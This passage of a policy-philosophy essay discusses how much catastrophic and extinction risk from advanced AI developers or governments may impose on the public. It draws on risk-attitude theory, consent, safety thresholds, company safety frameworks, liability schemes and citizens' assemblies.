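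There is some evidence that real people think this way. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 5 million, an 89 percent chance of 1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of 5 million to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. Removing an 89 percent chance of 1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair. Under expected utility, this cannot change which option is better, so no set of utilities fits both preferences. Buchak's formula fits both, for instance with r(x) = x² and 5 million worth twice as much as 1 million.

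Her theory lowers the acceptable level of catastrophic risk by less than one might expect. When that level is already small, using r(x) = x^2.5 divides it by roughly 2.5. The average American who would accept a 13.0 percent risk of extinction for ten times her present consumption would accept 5.4 percent if she were also this cautious. Raising θ, the measure of how quickly extra money loses its value, from 2 to 3 has a similar effect.

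Attitudes to risk matter most for gambles that nobody can repeat. If a friend offers a choice between 4 dollars and a coin toss that pays 10 dollars on heads and nothing on tails, people may reasonably disagree about which to take. If he offers the same choice a thousand times, nearly everyone should take the tosses, because the average will almost certainly be close to 5 dollars. A gamble with extinction never averages out like this, because no one can gamble again after the first loss.

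### Choosing for other people

Buchak's Risk Principle for choosing on someone's behalf is to use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise to assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. Whatever happens, the person then cannot complain that she would have been more cautious. Buchak compares this with a carpool driver who finds that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to stop for repairs and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why people may complain about too much risk but not about too little.

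Buchak applies the rule to climate change with invented figures. Unlimited emissions carry a 5 percent chance of drastic warming, which has a value of −10,000 for future people. If drastic warming doesn't occur, they gain 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of drastic warming to 1 percent, but future people gain nothing if it doesn't occur. The expected value is −25 for unlimited emissions and −100 for limited emissions, so expected utility favors unlimited emissions. With r(x) = x^2.5, the values are −764 and −248, so limiting emissions is better. We can't ask future people which attitude to risk they have, so Buchak concludes that we should choose the cautious policy for them.

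Pettigrew agrees with the idea behind the rule but finds it too strict, because it would forbid a risk even if the chance that the person would object were only one in a million. He would use whatever evidence we have about people's attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. In his example, eight roped hikers are climbing a dangerous mountain, and the leader must decide whether to go on before she can consult the others. She knows that five would accept the risk of serious injury to reach the summit and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

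On either version, a bold founder may not rely on his own attitude to risk when he gambles with other people's lives. The rule also applies to a cautious leader. If she knew that everyone affected wanted to take a risk, Buchak's principle would require her to take it for them, even if she would have refused it for herself.

### When caution favors extinction

Pettigrew uses this reasoning to reach a conclusion he calls "a little alarming". His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. In the usual argument for it, the value of each possible future is its total happiness minus its total suffering, and we should choose whatever has the highest expected value. Pettigrew values each future in the same way but ranks the options by Buchak's formula instead of expected value.

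In his model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion years in great happiness and a 1 in 10 million chance of lasting as long in misery that is as bad as the happiness is good. There is a 1 percent chance of extinction within a century, and all other futures are middling and matter little compared with the two extremes. Expected utility favors preventing extinction because the wonderful future is 100 times as likely as the terrible one. With r(x) = x^1.5, however, the wonderful future gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million and the terrible one about 1 in 6.7 million. The terrible future then counts for more, so a charity that works for a painless end to humanity comes out ahead of one that tries to prevent extinction.

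Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this result, and he says he doesn't know what to conclude. The result depends heavily on how unlikely the two long futures are, because his formula discounts a tiny chance of a very good outcome far more than a moderate chance. If both long futures were 100 times as likely, at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the same attitude to risk would favor preventing extinction.

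Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a more practical objection. Someone who fears a miserable future could work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to replace a chance of misery with an equal chance of a good future than of extinction. They also doubt that humanity would ever die out voluntarily, and they think hastening extinction by other means could make a miserable future more likely.

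The argument does show that a cautious attitude need not favor holding back, since holding back sometimes leads to the bad outcomes that caution guards against. The military leaders in the first section faced almost certain defeat without a dangerous weapons program. For them, going ahead was better if life after defeat was worth less than about 0.9 of life after victory. With a cautious attitude, r(x) = x², that threshold falls only to about 0.81, so leaders who deferred to a cautious public might still take the gamble.

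### The order of the sums

Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's method can use people's attitudes to risk and still fail to respect them. Pettigrew's reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), gives a simple example. Asa and Bea are both cautious. Under the first option, each gets 2 units of welfare for certain. Under the second, one of them gets 5 and the other gets nothing, depending on whether the stock market rises, which they think has a 50% chance of happening. With r(x) = x², each values the second option at 1.25, so both prefer the first. But the total is certain to be 5 under the second option and 4 under the first. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare before he applies an attitude to risk, so the attitude makes no difference here, and he would choose the second option even though both of them prefer the first.

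He replies that a decision-maker has to justify to people the attitude to risk she uses, not the choice itself. Asa and Bea each care about their own welfare, while the decision-maker cares about the total, so they are answering different questions. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. In a similar example of his own, where the totals are equal, the option that both people dislike is permissible under every possible attitude to risk. A decision-maker who chose it could hardly claim to have been guided by the two people's attitudes.

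This dispute matters less when the danger is a shared catastrophe. The total was certain because Asa did well whenever Bea did badly, and vice versa. Suppose they instead both get 5 if the market rises and nothing if it falls. Each still values the gamble at 1.25. The total is now either 10 or 0, which the formula values at 2.5, less than the safe total of 4. Pettigrew's method and Mogensen's give the same answer whenever people share an attitude to risk and the same outcomes are good or bad for all of them, as when everyone either prospers or dies.

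### People who may never exist

Mogensen's other objection is that we can't defer to the risk attitudes of people who might never exist. He argues that a person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero. If someone will exist in only some of the possible outcomes, we therefore can't work out what the gamble is worth to her. Almost any decision about humanity's distant future affects who will be born, so it raises this problem.

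One possible repair is to use the cautious formula to work out what a gamble is worth to the members of each possible population, assuming that population exists, and then apply the formula again across the populations. This method is not a good guide to the future, because it can treat a harmless addition as a serious loss. In Mogensen's example with three equally likely futures, adding one person with a life worth living to one of the futures, and changing nothing else, lowers the value of the gamble from 6.67 to 4.56. The value falls because two of the futures now contain the same people, so the method merges them and applies caution twice.

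Choices can also affect what attitudes people will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties or her stable thirties. A child born in her twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A child born in her thirties would be sure of a satisfactory life and would grow up fond of risk. If she ought to defer to the attitude of whichever child she has, either choice is wrong, because the cautious child's attitude implies that she should have waited and the risk-loving child's implies that she should have taken the gamble.

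These problems are serious for decisions about the next thousand years, but less so for a launch that could kill everyone next year, because some eight billion people already exist and most of them have an attitude to risk. Mogensen thinks it would be reasonable to apply the ideal of respect only to people who are certain to exist and to leave everyone else to a more impersonal part of morality. Kumar, writing on risks to future generations, thinks it would be a mistake to abandon the idea that a risky policy can wrong people in the further future. But the attitudes of living people could count even on Mogensen's narrower view.

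### The utilitarian reply

A utilitarian can reject deference to people's risk attitudes altogether. On this view, the right choice is the one that does the most good, and attitudes to risk are not part of the good. If a gamble frightens or angers people, that counts against it only because it makes their lives worse. Mogensen agrees that a duty to defer must rest on something other than good results, such as respect for people's authority over their own lives.

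The utilitarian still needs some attitude to risk to make a choice. If she thinks expected utility is the only correct one, she has a clear answer that applies to bold leaders and nervous citizens alike. In the example where success is worth 2, nobody may accept more than a 50 percent chance of failure. If she agrees with Buchak that many attitudes are reasonable, her position is weaker. A founder whose attitude is √x could then impose a 70 percent chance of failure on a public whose limit is 29.3 percent, only because he happened to be in charge.

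Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that we have much reason to defer, but on different grounds. They argue that a person's attitude to risk is a judgment about how to pursue her goals and does not show what is in her interest. They allow a possible exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, who act in other people's names. That exception could cover a president deciding about nuclear weapons or AI regulation, but not the head of an AI company, whom the public did not elect. A natural conclusion is that chief executives have no authority to gamble with the public's lives unless somebody gives it to them, since it would be odd if they were freer to do so than presidents.

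### Asking first

Consent is a separate issue from people's attitudes to risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has started to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver has at least asked. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, who was then about to release the AI model GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be putting at risk.

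The driver could wrong his passengers even if the jump were a good bet. Suppose he has only one passenger, who is having a heart attack, and jumping the gap would raise her chance of survival from 50 to 90 percent. If she is able to answer, the decision is hers, so he should still ask her, even if he knows that she usually likes taking risks.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think consent explains Pettigrew's mountain example better than giving extra weight to cautious people. The leader should turn back because going on would expose others to a serious danger they haven't accepted. A surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. They claim only that a duty to avoid unconsented risks fits common intuitions better, not that there really is such a duty.

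In its strictest form, such a duty would forbid anyone to impose any risk of death on a person who hasn't agreed to it. No large project could meet this standard, because even if all but one in a million people worldwide agreed to a new technology, about 8,000 would still refuse. Häggström cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: if everyone has a veto, projects that affect many people must stop, but if anyone lacks one, it is wrong to speak of informed consent. The strict rule would also forbid everyday activities such as driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them.

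Even delay might not satisfy a strict consent rule. If a successful AI would have cured a disease, the patients who die waiting for it never agreed to wait. If failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one, launching and delaying both break the rule, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, argues that AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces. For that chance he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction, which he calls his "Faust parameter".

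A company that delays its own product satisfies the consent rule if the rule covers only dangers that people actively create. A government ban is harder to justify, because it stops willing patients from getting the treatment. So consent favors delay only if causing harm is worse than allowing it. Many people believe this to some degree, and the law often reflects it, but a strict utilitarian would reject it.

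There is also a more practical reason to treat the two differently: a company that waits a year can still launch afterward, when it knows more and has had time to ask more people, but it can't undo a launch that kills everyone. This supports a temporary delay more than a permanent ban, and is a weaker reason to wait if other dangers are growing during the delay.

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit decisions on this scale. He calls instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. That would give a decision democratic authority, but people who voted against the technology would still bear a risk they had not agreed to.

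Anyone who asks people to consent to a risk must also say what the consent covers. Häggström warns that even if each new AI model were limited to a 2 percent risk of human extinction, the risk would soon add up. If every release carried that risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 of them. People who would accept the risk of a single release might well refuse the whole series.

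### Attitudes and mistaken beliefs

A government can defer to people's attitudes to risk without accepting their estimates of the danger. Buchak requires a decision-maker to use reasonable probabilities. Suppose people would accept a 1 percent risk from the soil microbe in the first section, but they believe the risk is 30 percent, and careful field trials put it at one in a million. A government that approved the microbe would respect their attitude to risk but go against their opinion. It would also have to reject a microbe that the public thought harmless if the trials put the danger at 20 percent.

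This distinction works less well when the evidence doesn't settle the odds. Pettigrew describes a version of the stock market example in which Asa and Bea have the same evidence, but Asa puts the chance of a rise at 50 percent and Bea puts it at 25 percent. Neither is irrational. For a gamble that pays 5 if the market rises and nothing otherwise, Asa's expected value is 2.5 and Bea's is 1.25, so Asa prefers it to a certain 2 and Bea does not. Pettigrew argues that someone choosing for both should use probabilities she can justify to each of them, perhaps a mixture of theirs. If everyone affected agreed on a reasonable estimate, she should use it even if her own was different.

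The dangers of advanced AI are closer to this case than to the microbe. In the Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell within the range that heads of AI companies have mentioned for a catastrophe, so leaders can't simply dismiss it as ignorance. Some of the public's beliefs may therefore deserve weight alongside its attitudes to risk, though beliefs that ignore the evidence do not.

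A company could also get around the public's attitude by controlling the risk estimate. If people would accept a 5 percent risk, the company could simply announce that the risk is 4 percent. Häggström thinks developers should have to show before release that the danger is small, and that their current tests don't show this. Deferring to the public's attitude would mean little unless the estimate came from people who gain nothing from a low figure.

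### Whose attitude counts?

Even if everyone agreed to defer to the public, they would need a way to combine many attitudes into one limit. Suppose the five people in the table above form a society, and a gamble will affect them all equally. The mean of their cutoffs is 43.1 percent, the median is 37.0 percent and the most cautious person's is 24.2 percent. Pettigrew suggests averaging the functions instead of the cutoffs, which gives 39.6 percent with equal weights. Of these four limits, only the mean cutoff would allow a gamble with a 41 percent chance of failure, which three of the five people would refuse.

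A few enthusiasts can also raise the mean a long way, as one person did in the first section's example. Averaging the functions reduces this problem but does not remove it. It also requires researchers to separate people's attitudes to risk from how much they value each outcome, which is much harder than asking them for a cutoff.

Letting the most cautious person decide would protect everyone who objects. Buchak sees some merit in this but does not endorse it, because it ignores the preferences of everyone less cautious. Pettigrew objects that a reasonable person could be cautious enough to oppose all nuclear power, yet a government may build nuclear power stations if the great majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers.

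He would instead give cautious people extra weight without giving them a veto. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this has no principled basis. They suggest it would be fairer to use the average of all reasonable attitudes, or to call one option better only when it is better under every reasonable attitude. If the five attitudes in the table were the only reasonable ones, risks below 24.2 percent would be acceptable under the second rule and those above 75 percent would not. The rule would not settle the wide range in between, where people disagree and most need guidance.

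Consent is a better reason to lean toward caution than any of these formulas. A person who wanted the gamble and doesn't get it usually stays where she was, while a person who is forced into it may die. The median risk tolerance seems a better starting point than the mean for a danger that nobody can escape, because a few enthusiasts can't move it much. But a majority that accepts a risk also imposes it on the minority, which is a reason to set the limit somewhat below the median, though how far below is a matter of judgment. The case for caution is weaker when refusing the risk would itself cause deaths.

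It is also hard to decide which population to count. Buchak says that a policy, national or global, should respond to the "people in its charge". For most national decisions, these are the country's own citizens. But Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's population, so a vote in the United States on a risk of global catastrophe would leave out most of the people at risk. Buchak allows a small group to decide for a larger one if the larger group has authorized it or if the small group is representative. She uses these conditions to explain why living people can't simply choose for future ones. Americans meet neither condition with respect to the rest of the world.

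A global limit could be higher or lower than an American one. The previous section's calculation that poorer people would accept larger risks assumed they would share in the gains. A farmer in Malawi who expects to get nothing from an American AI company's success has a cutoff of zero, however bold she is. If most people in the world expected the same, the global median cutoff would also be zero. It would rise only if they had good reason to expect a share of the gains.

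## Could public attitudes restrain competitors?

Suppose Americans agreed that nobody should run more than a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and Congress made this the law. The law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Americans would still face the risk they had voted against, and they would lose the race as well. As the simple race between two states showed, a state that holds back alone can end up worse off than if it had raced. A company that did what its public wanted could lose in the same way to a competitor that didn't.

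Within one country, a law solves this problem by restraining all companies equally. That could matter a great deal for AI, because California is home to a majority of the industry's largest companies, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025).

A law may even restrain a foreign rival that is racing mainly out of fear. When the danger is large enough to make the race a stag hunt, a rival will hold back if it is confident enough that the Americans will too. A president's promise might not convince it, but a popular law that the next president couldn't easily repeal might. This can work only if the rival's government also thinks the danger is large.

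### How safe is safe enough?

Before a law can enforce the public's attitude to risk, someone has to express that attitude as a number. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces this practice to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr looked at the everyday risks people already accept to decide how safe was safe enough. He proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and that designers should aim for a far lower risk.

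Heads of AI companies have mentioned a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If that risk were spread evenly over ten years and the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 to 2.8 percent, or roughly 100 to 280 times Starr's upper limit.

His limit applies to individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. Engineers also consider societal risk, the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. Suppose a technology gives each of the world's eight billion people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. If the deaths happen separately, about 800,000 people die every year. If the technology can only kill everyone at once, probably nobody dies, but there is about a 1 percent chance that humanity ends within a century. Individual risk is the same in both cases, so a limit on it treats them alike.

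To limit societal risk, a regulator decides how much rarer an accident must be as the number of deaths rises. Suppose it allows accidents that kill 100 people to happen once in 10,000 years. If an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 100 times rarer, the regulator allows accidents that kill 10,000 people to happen once in a million years. A public that especially disliked losing many people at once might want those larger accidents to be rarer still, perhaps once in 100 million years.

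Even the milder rule, extended to eight billion deaths, would limit the chance of extinction to one in 800 billion per year. No test could show that a technology was that safe, because experts sometimes overlook something important, as the designers of Castle Bravo did. A regulator would have to set a looser limit on extinction risk that somebody could check, or ban the technology.

Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate a risk, and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over both jobs and are using a supposed race with China to justify weaker standards for military AI. They regard warnings about extinction as speculative, but their objection to developers deciding how much risk is acceptable applies to any danger the public would share.

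Nuclear history also shows how narrow such limits can be. Starr proposed his for power stations, not for weapons. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite a combined forecast of a 0.38 percent chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Even if such a war killed only one American in ten, each American's yearly risk would be almost four times Starr's upper limit. A country can be strict about its power stations and still live with a larger risk from rivalry with another country, so strict rules for ordinary AI products would not guarantee strict rules for an AI race.

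### What AI companies say they will accept

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how the companies intend to handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

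All twelve scored below 25 percent for defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company will accept. A full definition would state both a harm and the highest acceptable probability of it, and no company gave one. This is what four of the best-known developers offered instead:

| Developer | Harm described in its framework | Score for defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | 22% |
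| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Below 10% |

OpenAI's entry defines severe harm but doesn't specify whether the company would accept a 1 in 10 or a 1 in a million chance of it. xAI names a smaller harm but may not be more cautious, because it might tolerate a higher probability. xAI also set no tolerance for losing control of an AI system. Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

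OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against their competitors'. Anthropic wrote that if another developer had built equally dangerous AI without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would be adding little to the risk. A second system would add little if all the systems would fail for the same reason, but a good deal if each could fail independently. Clauses like this also let one careless company lower everyone's standards, like the most reckless player in Polborn's model.

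The scores measure what companies wrote, and how the companies act may be better or worse. xAI, for instance, promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They scored Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause.

Governments have begun to make these documents enforceable. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. That is tiny compared with what a company could gain by winning an AI race, and a company can lower its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

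### Making developers pay

In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage a launch, because a player that waits would suffer from it too. Legal liability can discourage one, because it falls only on the player that launches. In the earlier example, the prize was 1, each player lost 9 in a catastrophe, and deployment had a 20 percent chance of going wrong. Leading was better than following by 0.7. If the leader also had to pay 3.5 whenever its system failed, it would expect to pay 0.7 and would no longer gain by going first.

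A liability of 3.5 times the prize would stop this launch, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan goes further and wants players to launch only when they would benefit jointly, even if the prize is much larger. That requires a liability of twice each player's loss in a catastrophe, or 18 in this example, because every launch endangers both players. He accepts that no company or government could put up twice the loss from global ruin, but points out that a smaller liability would still discourage some launches.

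Bankruptcy limits how much a company can pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a company owns 500 billion dollars, and a court values each life at 10 million. If an accident kills 10,000 people, the company can pay the full 100 billion. If it kills a million people, the harm is 10 trillion dollars, and the company can pay only a twentieth of that. A 1 percent chance of the larger accident therefore has an expected cost of 100 billion dollars to the public but only 5 billion to the company. If safety work costing 20 billion would remove the danger, the public would want the company to do it, but the company would save money on average by taking the risk.

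No one would be left to collect the money after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so Tan proposes that developers deposit it in advance and lose it if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. This would work better than his formula suggests, because in the formula a developer pays only when its system fails. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 0.7 would stop the launch in the example, and a deposit of 3.6 would have the same effect as one of 18 that is lost only on failure.

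These are still enormous sums, since a company that hoped to win 10 trillion dollars would have to deposit 7 trillion. But with a deposit of this kind, the public's attitude to risk could have a direct effect, because auditors could refuse to certify any system whose estimated risk was above the public's limit.

Liability also requires an authority that every competitor must obey. If only American developers had to make the deposit, they might wait while a foreign rival launched, and the danger to everyone would remain. The players in Tan's model are countries, and no court can force both the United States and China to pay. Liability is therefore more useful against companies in one country, and against disasters that both the company and the courts would survive.

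### Deliberation or cost-benefit analysis?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the experts who study human extinction should not decide for everyone else how to face it. Both worked in the field, at Oxford and Cambridge. They say its most influential approach combines three unusual beliefs: that technology should turn people into something better than human, that we should create as much total happiness as possible, and that the distant future matters most. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the belief about happiness. They also point out that much of the field's money has come from a few billionaires.

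These beliefs can affect how much risk seems acceptable. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to develop advanced technology, so a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without it would count as a catastrophe, as extinction would. In the previous section's example, success was worth 2, the status quo 1 and failure 0, so a person with a neutral attitude to risk would accept a chance of failure of up to 50 percent. If she thought life without the new technology was worth only 0.2 instead of 1, she would accept a chance of up to 90 percent.

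Few researchers in the field would go that far. Two outcomes can both be called catastrophes without being equally bad, and delaying a technology is different from giving it up forever. But the example supports Cremer and Kemp's main point, that experts can build their own values into seemingly neutral risk assessments. They say that unrepresentative views may be correct, but that relying on them alone is dangerous when nobody is sure which moral theory is right.

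One proposed remedy is to research what ordinary people think about extinction and hold public deliberation about what to do. Its proponents want decisions to be both democratic and risk-averse. These aims can conflict, since a majority might vote for a risky option.

Shulman and Thornley also think governments shouldn't base their policy on the distant future, although they are more sympathetic to people who worry about it. A government that consistently based its policy on the distant future would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley would instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with what citizens would pay for the protection.

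They consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a disaster from AI, engineered diseases or nuclear war at 17 percent or more over the next century. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. Such a disaster would kill at least five in nine people, so an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident and about ten times Starr's upper limit for nuclear power.

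If Americans would pay 10 million dollars to avoid one death, reducing this risk by a hundredth is worth about 1,000 dollars to each of them, or 340 billion dollars to the country. Ord's estimates are partly guesswork, especially for AI, but if the true risk were a tenth as high, the same proportional reduction would still be worth 34 billion dollars. Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter.

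A country can develop better protective equipment, or prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, without falling behind foreign rivals. Slowing AI is harder to justify, because a government also has to count what its citizens would lose if a rival won the race to develop it. In a prisoner's dilemma, building the dangerous technology could pass a cost-benefit test.

The analysis also leaves out any special horror people feel at everyone dying together. Public deliberation could show how strong that feeling is, but it takes time to organize. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis, so they could start spending more on prevention in the meantime.

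### Would the public choose well?

Experts may object that most people are bad at judging rare dangers. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* responds that citizens are well suited to deciding how much risk society should bear for a given purpose, but less suited to diagnosing an urgent technical problem. Starr divided the work in much the same way.

This leaves experts to estimate the odds, and they may disagree so much that the decision depends on which expert is asked. The public may have views about whom to ask. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, in which 57 percent trusted universities to develop and use AI responsibly and 10 percent trusted technology companies.

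People may also care too little about future generations. Shulman and Thornley reply that a policy based on the interests of people alive today would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one devoted to the distant future. This is plausible because most disasters that could end humanity soon would also kill the people alive now. But such a policy would neglect measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people who care about the distant future should try to persuade their fellow citizens to fund such measures.

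A harder objection is that the public may want its country to race. In the first section's weapons program example, ordinary citizens could agree with their leaders that a 10 percent risk of extinction was better than almost certain defeat. Giving such a public more power would not slow the race.

A government could ask citizens how much catastrophic risk they would accept if rivals held back, and how much if they didn't. Suppose the median answers were 1 percent and 15 percent. The government could offer to keep to the 1 percent limit for as long as its rivals did, with inspectors to check. Citizens who didn't want their country to stop alone might still support this offer. But leaders who wanted to race could exaggerate a rival's progress to get the higher limit, so the public would also need reliable information about the rival.

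### What voters and assemblies have decided

Voters have come closest to a binding decision on AI by voting on data centers, the large computing facilities that AI needs. At least 38 jurisdictions did so in the American elections of November 3, 2026. According to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026), at least 12 places restricted the size of data centers and six others stopped or banned construction. Only Harwood, North Dakota, voted in their favor.

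These votes are weak evidence of attitudes to catastrophe. In a June poll that KJZZ cites, 77 percent of Americans worried that data centers would raise the price of electricity. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 percent of voters called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress. But 55 percent of voters in Ohio, where 21 of the local measures were on the ballot, said the subject was a crucial or major factor.

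The Cato Institute, which favors free markets, warns that restrictions may drive construction elsewhere. It mentions Google's announced $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but has no evidence that the votes caused this investment. Still, a town's ban doesn't stop a company from building in the next town or abroad, so it restrains competitors even less than a national law would.

Companies can also use direct democracy for their own purposes. In December 2025, OpenAI proposed a California ballot measure on the safety of AI companions, especially for children. Klaus and colleagues note that voters have rarely, if ever, had a direct say on technologies such as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. In one exception, Austrians voted in 1978 against opening a completed nuclear power station, and it never operated.

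Citizens' assemblies have discussed AI more broadly, but had no power to decide anything. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days learning about AI and debating it. The organizers had written to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered and 177 volunteered. They drew the 40 from these volunteers by a lottery, weighted to make the group resemble the population. The volunteers were somewhat better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right, and the weighting corrected only some of these differences.

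In the survey before the assembly, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, and asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves. But the EPFL AI Center's summary of the proposals doesn't include a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe.

A year later, a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens, drawn from every country in the European Union, gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. AI was one of several subjects they discussed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said only that the recommendations would inform its work. In Britain, a June 2026 report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving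 public a voice on AI* urged the government to create a permanent assembly on AI.

None of these bodies could bind a foreign rival. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore proposes a worldwide process instead. Within months, AI companies would start using their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. Citizens would then hold discussions online, followed by local and national assemblies leading up to a global one.

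This plan would initially give the companies a lot of influence over a process meant to restrain them. Landemore acknowledges that their models may distort the answers, so she wants people to debate and correct the first draft. The result would have no legal force, but she expects it to gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

She also suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favorable terms for buying chips and computing power. This would give a competitor a material reason to cooperate, regardless of its own public's views. But the threat would have little effect on a country that could make enough advanced chips for itself, and it would work only if the countries that control the supply were willing to carry it out.
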